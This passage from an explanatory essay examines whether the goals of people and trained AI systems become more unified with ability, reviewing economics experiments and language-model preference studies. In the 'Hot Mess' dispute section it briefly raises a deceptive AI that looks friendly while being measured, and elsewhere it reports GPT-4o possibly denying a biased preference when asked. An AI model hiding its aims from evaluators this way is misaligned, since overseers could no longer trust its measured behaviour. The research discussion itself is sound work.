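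The 2008 working paper *Cognitive Skills Explain Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment among Truckers* reports that trainee truckers in the top quarter on an IQ test were about 25 percent more likely than those in the bottom quarter to choose consistently when a lottery's odds were known. The difference was about 18 percent when they did not know the exact odds, and about 15 percent when they chose between earlier and later payments.

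The evidence for such a link is weaker among children. Harbaugh and colleagues had math scores for 37 of their sixth graders. A score two standard deviations higher went with about 25 percent fewer violations, but in such a small group this could easily be due to chance.

### Fewer goals or fewer mistakes?

Consistency scores don't measure how many goals a person has, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer goals. Undergraduates probably have more goals than second graders, since they also think about careers, money and politics, yet they make fewer contradictory choices about chips and juice.

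Some of the second graders' violations were clearly mistakes. After the first round, everyone went through the pages again and could change their answers, and they could change their answer once more on the page that counted. Second graders changed two answers on average, and those who changed more ended up with fewer violations than their first answers would predict. Changing answers did not help the older groups, and Harbaugh and colleagues suspect that the people who changed them had no strong preference to begin with.

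Fatigue can also help separate goals from mistakes, because a tired person presumably still wants the same things. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) compared people's choices about uncertain gains and losses before and after they either did 60 to 90 minutes of demanding mental work or watched relaxing videos. It concluded that fatigue makes economic preferences less stable. If an hour of hard work can do this, we should be slow to attribute a similar difference between two people to how many goals they have.

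Burks and colleagues found that trainees with higher IQ scores were more patient and more willing to take calculated risks. They think that ability does more than prevent errors. If less able trainees differed only in making more errors, they argue, those trainees' choices would be more scattered but the same on average, just as people who are bad at addition don't all get answers that are too low.

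Other economists have replied that random errors can also shift the average. Suppose a person would really prefer the lottery in eight of ten choices, but clicks at random a fifth of the time. On average they will choose the lottery

$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7.4$$

times, and look more cautious than they are. Someone who really prefers it twice will choose it 2.6 times and look bolder. Whether error looks like caution therefore depends on which choices the experimenter offers.

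Patience is more relevant to unification, because a person whose preferences reverse as a reward gets close does not rank rewards consistently over time. If more able people gave less extra weight to immediate rewards, they would stick to more of their plans. Consistent with this, Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro found that more able people were more patient when one reward was immediate, but not when both were delayed. They also list several other studies that link ability to patience, one with a large representative sample. But among the trainee drivers, patience increased with IQ by a similar amount whether or not one of the payments was immediate. This suggests that the more able drivers cared more about later rewards in general, which would not make their preferences less likely to reverse.

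### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023, a machine-learning researcher made an early attempt to look beyond people, testing his suspicion that more intelligent things are less coherent, meaning that a single fixed utility function explains their behavior less well. Four volunteers listed a total of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organizations. Five volunteers then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. All the volunteers had a PhD or were working towards one, and the researcher did not tell them his hypothesis.

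Within each of three groups (organizations, AI models, and living things including people), those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The researcher presented this as a pilot study based on the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. He added that we understand less of what a more intelligent creature is doing, so it may look incoherent when it isn't.

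One critic in the online discussion suggested that the raters had taken "coherent" to mean "easy to describe". An oak tree is easier to describe than a rat, but the rat is the better example of something that pursues a goal, because a thirsty rat will learn to press a lever for water. Another critic noted that the survey's results for the people on the list, the most relevant cases here, give little support to the hypothesis.

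The result for organizations may come from the way the volunteer chose them. Suppose an organization becomes well known only if its scores for intelligence and coherence, each out of 10, add up to at least 10. A well-known organization that scores 3 for intelligence must score at least 7 for coherence, while one that scores 9 for intelligence may score as little as 1. A list of well-known organizations would show a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence even if there were none among organizations in general.

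Another objection, from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, was that the trend matters less than it seems to. A person may be much less coherent than an amoeba but can still kill millions of amoebas by pouring bleach down a drain. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, yet its laws bind everyone in the country. The researcher had partly anticipated this. If a system's effectiveness is its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently, a system with an ability of 10 and a share of 90 percent has an effectiveness of 9, while one with an ability of 1,000 and a share of 50 percent has an effectiveness of 500.

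Another commenter applied the same formula to training. Developers select AI systems for effectiveness, and a system that undermines its own work is less effective, so training should favor coherence as well as intelligence. This is a reason to expect some unification, but it also implies that developers would accept a less coherent system if it were capable enough to compensate.

### Contracts between subagents

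John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* gives a theoretical reason to think that a system can stay divided into subagents without harming itself. It models incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Such a committee never agrees to a series of changes that returns it to where it started at a loss, because no member accepts a loss. Wentworth suggested that people might work like this, as financial markets do.

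He later changed his mind. According to *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the members of such a committee can usually do better by making a contract, after which the committee acts on a single ranking.

Suppose a person has one subagent that cares about success and another that cares about quiet, and they value three jobs as follows.

| Job | Value to the success subagent | Value to the quiet subagent |
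|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1 | 2 |
| Manager | 3 | 1 |
| Archivist | 2 | 3 |

The person is equally likely to start as a clerk or as a manager. A clerk will get an offer to become a manager, and a manager will get an offer to become an archivist. The quiet subagent vetoes the first move and the success subagent vetoes the second, so the person never changes jobs. On average, the success subagent gets 2 and the quiet subagent gets 1.5.

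If both subagents agree in advance to give up these vetoes, a clerk becomes a manager and a manager becomes an archivist. This raises the subagents' averages to 2.5 and 2. The person now ranks the archivist's job first, the manager's second and the clerk's third.

The exchange may need adjusting for both subagents to gain. If the person had a three in four chance of starting as a manager, giving up both vetoes would reduce the success subagent's average from 2.5 to 2.25. If the two instead use a lottery in which the success subagent has only a one in three chance of giving up its veto, its average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and the quiet subagent's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

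The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The subagents make the contract before they know where the person will start. If the quiet subagent already knew that the person was a clerk, it would refuse.
- The contract is binding. When the clerk's offer arrives, the quiet subagent loses by keeping its word.
- Both subagents expect the same offers with the same probabilities.
- They can agree on how to share the gains, and reaching an agreement costs less than it is worth.
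- The offers that compensate each subagent can really occur.

Each of these assumptions can fail. Economists have shown that two parties with private information sometimes can't complete a deal that would benefit both. The last assumption is doubtful for choices that people make only once. If two castaways find a lifeboat with one seat, no later trade can repay the one who stays behind. Someone who has to choose between emigrating and caring for a parent may be in a similar position.

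A critic of the argument also pointed out that foresight can sometimes replace a contract. If a clerk knows that the manager's job leads to the archivist's, both subagents can approve the two moves as one plan, since both prefer the archivist's job to the clerk's. The clerk doesn't have to rank the manager's job against either of the others. A clerk who doesn't know this misses a better job without noticing, and so has no reason to change their preferences. On this view, an agent can keep incomplete preferences and still avoid knowingly choosing a worse series of moves.

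Foresight helps less in the original example, because the person has to decide which moves to accept before learning where they will start. A process outside the agent can also respond to losses that the agent misses. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that evolution or the training of a network might complete an agent's preferences in this way. This makes the argument more relevant to trained networks than to adults, but only where the conflict lowers the score during training.

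### Are personal rules contracts?

People make agreements with themselves much like these contracts. Someone might decide to accept every late meeting during the week but never to work on a Sunday. They give up some evenings of rest and one day of work, but this may serve both their desire for rest and their ambition better than arguing with themselves about every request. In Ainslie's bundling, people similarly treat one choice as deciding a whole series.

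Personal rules are hard to enforce, because the person who makes a New Year's resolution can also cancel it. Bundling provides some penalty, since a person who breaks a rule today has less reason to expect to keep it tomorrow. But the penalty is not always enough. People in the beeper study sometimes gave in to desires they were trying to resist.

Personal rules also cover few of the choices a person could face. A complete ranking of 100 outcomes requires 4,950 pairwise comparisons, and a rule against working on Sundays settles only a few of them. If a colleague has an emergency on a Sunday, the person has to decide again whether work or rest matters more. Many rules seem to keep goals apart so that people rarely have to choose between them.

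If the parts of a person's mind replaced vetoes with contracts as the person matured, the person should become more willing to trade. A committee with vetoes tends to keep whatever it has, and so do people, who usually demand more money to give up an object than they would have paid to get it (the endowment effect). But Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001), in *Are adults better behaved than children?*, found that large increases in age do not reduce this effect. This is only weak evidence against the contract argument, because someone with a single goal might also be reluctant to trade, for instance if they dislike losses more than they like gains.

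### Does reflection merge values?

Some philosophers describe reflection as a process that makes a person's values fit together. John Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and their judgments about particular cases to fit each other. Harry Frankfurt thought that a person torn between two desires can become wholehearted by deciding which one to identify with. On this view, every conflict a person settles becomes a precedent for later ones, and someone who reflected for long enough would come close to having a single ranking of their values.

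Isaiah Berlin held that some conflicts between values are permanent. He thought liberty and equality, for example, are both valuable for their own sake, but that a society can't maximize both. Someone who reflects on this will understand the choice better, but won't find a common aim behind the two values that settles it. Reflection can also add values. Someone who thinks about how farmers treat animals may come to care about animals without caring any less about good food or family traditions.

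A person can acquire consistency as an additional goal. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics faculty and graduate students as their standard of adult rationality. These participants knew the theory behind the test, and they said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing contradictions than about getting the snacks they liked. Most of them did well by taking as much as possible of one good, which they knew would make their choices consistent.

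The disagreement is partly about whether people settle conflicts between their goals faster than they add new ones. Ten goals can conflict in 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Suppose someone settles five potential conflicts a year by thinking about them. They fall further behind if they take up a new goal every year, but if they take one up only every five years, they settle 25 conflicts in the time it takes to add ten, and their values gradually merge. Neither side has measured these rates in real people.

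In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people with a similar level of education. The order of the dilemmas influenced the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's, and encouraging people to reflect made no clear difference. Years of professional reflection evidently don't remove this kind of inconsistency, even in people's own field. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, and being influenced by their order looks more like an error than a conflict between goals.

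### The narrow range of human ability

Even if there were a clear trend among people, we could infer little from it about systems far more capable than any person. The most and least able of the trainee drivers had brains of similar size, had been learning for a few decades, and could think deliberately about only one thing at a time. None could rewrite their own motives. A system without these limits might settle conflicts in ways no person can, or it might have so many more goals that more conflicts between them go unsettled.

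An invented example shows how misleading a narrow range can be. Suppose that a system of ability $c$ faces $c$ conflicts between its goals and has the resources to settle $c^2/100$ of them. The number it leaves unsettled is

$$u = c - \frac{c^2}{100}$$

In this example, the number of unsettled conflicts rises until ability reaches 50, then falls to zero at 100. If human ability ranges only from 9 to 11, the number rises from about 8.2 to 9.8 over that range, and a researcher who studied only people would conclude that ability makes a mind less unified. The curve is so close to a straight line there that the researcher could hardly distinguish it from one that keeps rising forever.

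## How unified are the goals of trained networks when measured?

Researchers can also test trained networks directly. Most of these tests use large language models, because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers. Some researchers measure whether a model's mistakes vary between attempts, and others measure whether one utility function predicts its choices. In the second kind of test, saying that a model prefers an option means only that the model usually picks it.

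### Mistakes that vary between attempts

A model that always fails in the same way might be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that fails differently each time doesn't seem to be pursuing anything consistently. To measure which is more common, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

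Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}$$

Suppose a model tries two programming problems ten times each. Each problem has one automatic test, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

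| | Passes out of 10 | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Second problem | 8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.04 | 0.16 | 1.20 |

The error-incoherence is 0.16 divided by 1.20, or about 13 percent. If a better model passes the first test half the time, its total error falls to 0.70 but its total variance rises to 0.41, so its error-incoherence is about 59 percent.

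If a model passes a single test in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, its error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence on that test, the ratio of variance to error, is $p$. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" just by starting to solve problems it used to fail every time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge questions, real software problems, and questionnaires on topics such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. Each model tried each question at least 30 times. For the science and general knowledge questions, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples.

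Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each science question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied more. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

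As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general knowledge questions became less incoherent, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though this last trend was noisy. Changes in pass rates might explain the difference. A larger model may go from usually right to always right on some easy questions, so the errors that remain are the ones it makes every time. On hard questions, it may go from never right to sometimes right, which makes its errors less consistent.

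In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

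### The dispute over "incoherence"

In February 2026, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent, although it would hardly ever be wrong. The critic saw nothing reassuring about the second model.

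The critic also thought the paper exaggerated the effect of size, since coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. The critic dismissed the optimizer experiment because the small networks missed the lowest point through lack of ability rather than by aiming at the wrong point.

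One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of this, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They still regard the result about long tasks as their most robust finding. In later comments, the researchers added that the measure would still detect a deceptive AI, because an AI that consistently brought about an outcome nobody wanted would have a high bias. The critic had earlier told another commenter that such an AI might look friendly while anyone was measuring it.

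Another commenter thought the result about long tasks was obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But making more mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that variance accounts for a larger share of the error. On a single test, a model that passes less often has a lower error-incoherence, so error-incoherence could easily have fallen on long tasks.

The more important problem for the bridge argument is that error-incoherence does not measure goal pluralism. The animal whose parts voted on feeding sites would make the same circular choices on every attempt, so its choices would have no variance even though no fixed ranking fits them. A good rock-paper-scissors player, by contrast, has the single goal of winning but varies its moves on purpose. The measure also requires a right answer, and there often isn't one when two goals conflict.

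Variance in what a model says it wants would be more informative. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently on almost every attempt. A system with two goals that took control at different times might answer this way, but so might a system with no settled view that makes up an answer each time. The measure cannot distinguish between the two.

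### One utility function for 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that language models become unified as they grow. The study gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer.

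They allowed for some randomness by giving each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$. The probability that a model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If $x$ has an average of 1, $y$ has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the rest. This makes the test more demanding than simply finding some function that fits.

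The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models, and in the largest they appeared in fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent that coin flips would produce. The value larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models acquire value systems as they scale. If they are right, this supports the view that the goals of capable networks become unified.

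The basic result holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, using choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. One ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4 percent of the remaining choices on average and never less than 88.9 percent.

It is less clear that these rankings guide what models do. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its rankings in experiments on behavior and reports a gap between the rankings and the behavior. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one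 Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny such a preference when asked directly. A ranking fitted only to forced choices does not capture this kind of conflict.

Many of the comparisons are also very easy. Any system that has learned roughly what people think will rank a fall in poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid impact. Three outcomes drawn at random will often differ this much in value, so a low rate of circular preferences partly reflects agreement about easy cases rather than hard ones, where goals conflict.

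The order of the options also complicates the measurement. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picks the first option, the combined record shows it choosing each option half of the time, which looks like indifference even though the model chose firmly every time. They found that other superficial changes made little difference to the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They tested translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the questions, relabeling the options, and putting pages of software logs before the question.

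Later reviewers have been more cautious about the approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of revealed-preference tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It treats the question as open for models aligned with human preferences.

### Making one option better

Someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after it improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test whether the preferences in *Utility Engineering* extend to new cases. They took outcomes from that study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. An invented example is a drug that eases the symptoms of a disease, slows the disease or cures it. A model that chooses the drug that eases symptoms over a new park should also choose the cure over the park.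 If it chooses the park over the cure, but prefers the cure to the weaker drug, its preferences go in a circle.

Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 of these ladders and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed on a given ladder and alternative only if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one. They tested closed and open-weight models of several sizes, and the table gives the results for the GPT-5.4 family.

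| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply increase with capability. The middle-sized model did best with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the two larger ones without it.

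The percentages make the models look worse than they are, because one small dip anywhere on a six-step ladder counts as a failure. If a model got each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 74 percent of ladders ($0.95^6$), which is the rate GPT-5.4 Mini achieved with reasoning. By the same calculation, the worst result in the table corresponds to getting about 80 percent of steps right. Ajayi and colleagues accept that the test is unforgiving and also use other measures. They relied on Claude Opus 4.6 to write most of the ladders and on GPT-5.5 to confirm the order of the versions, so a model could fail partly by disagreeing with GPT-5.5.

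The conflict with *Utility Engineering* over model size may be smaller than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues compared models across a wide range of ability, whereas the GPT-5.4 results come from three models in one family. A trend across a wide range can disappear within a narrow one. Ajayi and colleagues suggest another explanation. The methods companies use to train small models on the output of large ones may make the small models more consistent.

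Reasoning also helped when Hägele and colleagues increased the reasoning budget: errors usually became slightly more consistent. Their finding that errors were more variable after longer reasoning came from picking out the attempts on which a model happened to reason for a long time, which is different from letting it reason. So models seem to contradict themselves less when they have time to think, much as second graders did when they could go back over their choices of snacks. In both cases, the improvement could come from correcting mistakes without changing the goals.

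### Several rankings in one model

A more direct way to look for plural goals is to test whether several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven models with public weights. The models compared every possible pair from sets of 50 items, with four wordings of the question and both orders of the options. In two tasks with no correct answer, they chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two people a runaway car should kill, a dilemma from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. In two factual tasks, they chose which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

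Some of the choices were circular. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether random noise could explain such patterns, using a stricter condition than the absence of circular preferences. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time. If it has one ranking and the same amount of noise affects every item, it should choose A over C at least 90 percent of the time. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition more than expected by chance, even with the wording and order fixed.

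This doesn't refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the model's formula gives A over B 92 percent of the time but A over C only 74 percent. This breaks the condition even though the average utilities give a single ranking. Uneven noise can't explain a true circle like the one about the athlete, though, because under the formula the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

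Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several rankings, each consistent by itself, and uses one of them for each answer. In the example of the three jobs, a model that picked at random each time between the rankings by pay, interest and location would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The table shows how many rankings they needed for each model. The count depends on how much each ranking is used, so two equally common rankings count as 2, while a split of 90 to 10 counts as about 1.4.

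| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

(An asterisk means that the fitting procedure did not settle properly. The procedure also becomes less reliable at around five rankings.)

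The factual tasks are a useful check on the others. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for the populations of cities, but it surely doesn't have five conflicting goals about them. It may be switching between rules of thumb, such as how famous a city is or which state it is in. The several rankings a model needs for moral dilemmas may also come from different ways of guessing. Gemma 3 12B is a better candidate for plural values, since it needed one ranking for both factual tasks and about two for the moral one. Gemma 4 31B, which is newer and larger, needed only one for the moral task but about three for the jokes. Chawla and colleagues found no simple pattern in which tasks produce several rankings.

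### People and models on the same measure

Chawla and colleagues also analyzed human answers to the Moral Machine and needed about 2.6 rankings to describe them, more than for three of the seven models and fewer than for the other four. But these answers came from a large crowd, and describing people who disagree with each other would take several rankings even if each person were perfectly consistent. We therefore can't use this figure to judge whether one person is more or less unified than one model.

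Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models discount future rewards, asking them to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and the fit was better for more capable models. A model that really valued rewards this way would reverse its preferences as a reward approached, as people do. This fits poorly with the claim that models acquire one stable utility function. However, one option was always immediate, so the study could not observe a reversal.

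Some of the other measures exist for only one side. Hägele and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues gave their tests only to models. It would be hard to measure error-incoherence in people, because someone who answered the same question 30 times would remember what they had said. (The 2023 survey did rank people and models on one list, but by opinion.)

Afriat's index is the most promising common measure, since Choi and colleagues already have scores for over a thousand Dutch adults. Mazeika and colleagues cite several budget tests in which earlier language models chose rationally, though only in a handful of situations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes to score models with the index and also to train them by penalizing low scores. If developers trained networks this way, the networks might become more consistent for a reason that has no parallel in people or companies. *The Innate Economic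 Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out tests of whether a preference between two options persists when more options are added. The results could be compared with those of decoy experiments, in which an added option misleads people and single ants but not ant colonies.

### Imitation

Even clear evidence of conflicting preferences in language models would be limited evidence about trained networks in general. Language models first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. Chawla and colleagues point out that millions of people with incompatible values wrote this text, and that the people whose feedback later shapes a model also disagree. They call the result a "parliament of thoughts". If this is why a model needs several preference rankings, it has picked up disagreements between people, and the same architecture trained on something else might not have them.

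A model could also imitate the conflicts within a single person. People write about wanting both to lose weight and to eat cake, and about choosing between money now and money later. GPT-4o's hyperbolic discount curve might come from text in which people discount the same way.

If networks seem to lack unified goals because they copy people, then counting them as a further example alongside human minds counts the human evidence twice.

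An example with invented numbers shows how much imitation could weaken the evidence. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of looking plural if networks naturally tend towards plural goals, and a 30 percent chance if they don't. A model that looks plural then favors the natural tendency by three to one. If imitation alone would also make a model look plural 80 percent of the time, the chances rise to 98 and 86 percent, and the same observation favors the natural tendency by only about 1.1 to one.

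The evidence for unified goals is also open to doubt. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models become more alike, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. A larger model may simply be better at predicting what most people would say, and its predictions will be consistent where most people agree. Developers also train their models to act as one particular assistant, which probably makes the answers more uniform. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, more successfully in larger models. This shows that the utilities are more than a pattern in the answers, but the activity could represent how good people generally consider an outcome to be.

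Models can also give inconsistent answers because they imitate badly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied what models say about the preferences of a person whose wishes they have read. If that person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a chair, they should be equally happy with the lamp or with the chair plus $10. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. Those judgments were about somebody else, but if a model answers questions about its own preferences by predicting what some character would say, similar errors could make it look as if it had conflicting goals.

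Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a language model only plays characters, and that it can play a huge number of them but has no fixed identity of its own. *Revealed Rationality* therefore suggests giving a model one role and testing for consistency within it. If the contradictions disappeared, they probably came from switching between characters, but any that remained might still come from imitating a conflicted character.

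In networks that never saw human text, variance can't come from human disagreement, but there is little evidence from such networks. The small networks that imitated an optimizer learned only from numbers, but they were copying a program with one objective, and their results varied because they copied it imperfectly. Dulberg and colleagues' reinforcement learners had no human text either, but their designers had divided them into modules by hand.

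A cleaner experiment would train two language models in the same way, one on text by people who largely agree about what matters and the other on text by people who don't. If both models had equally circular preferences, disagreement between authors could not be the cause. It would be hard to collect enough text for the first model, and each of its authors would presumably still want conflicting things. Researchers could instead generate the text artificially, from characters who each follow one fixed ranking, and then train the model further with rewards for several different tasks. Any conflict among its goals that appeared only in the second stage would be much better evidence that training can produce goal pluralism by itself.
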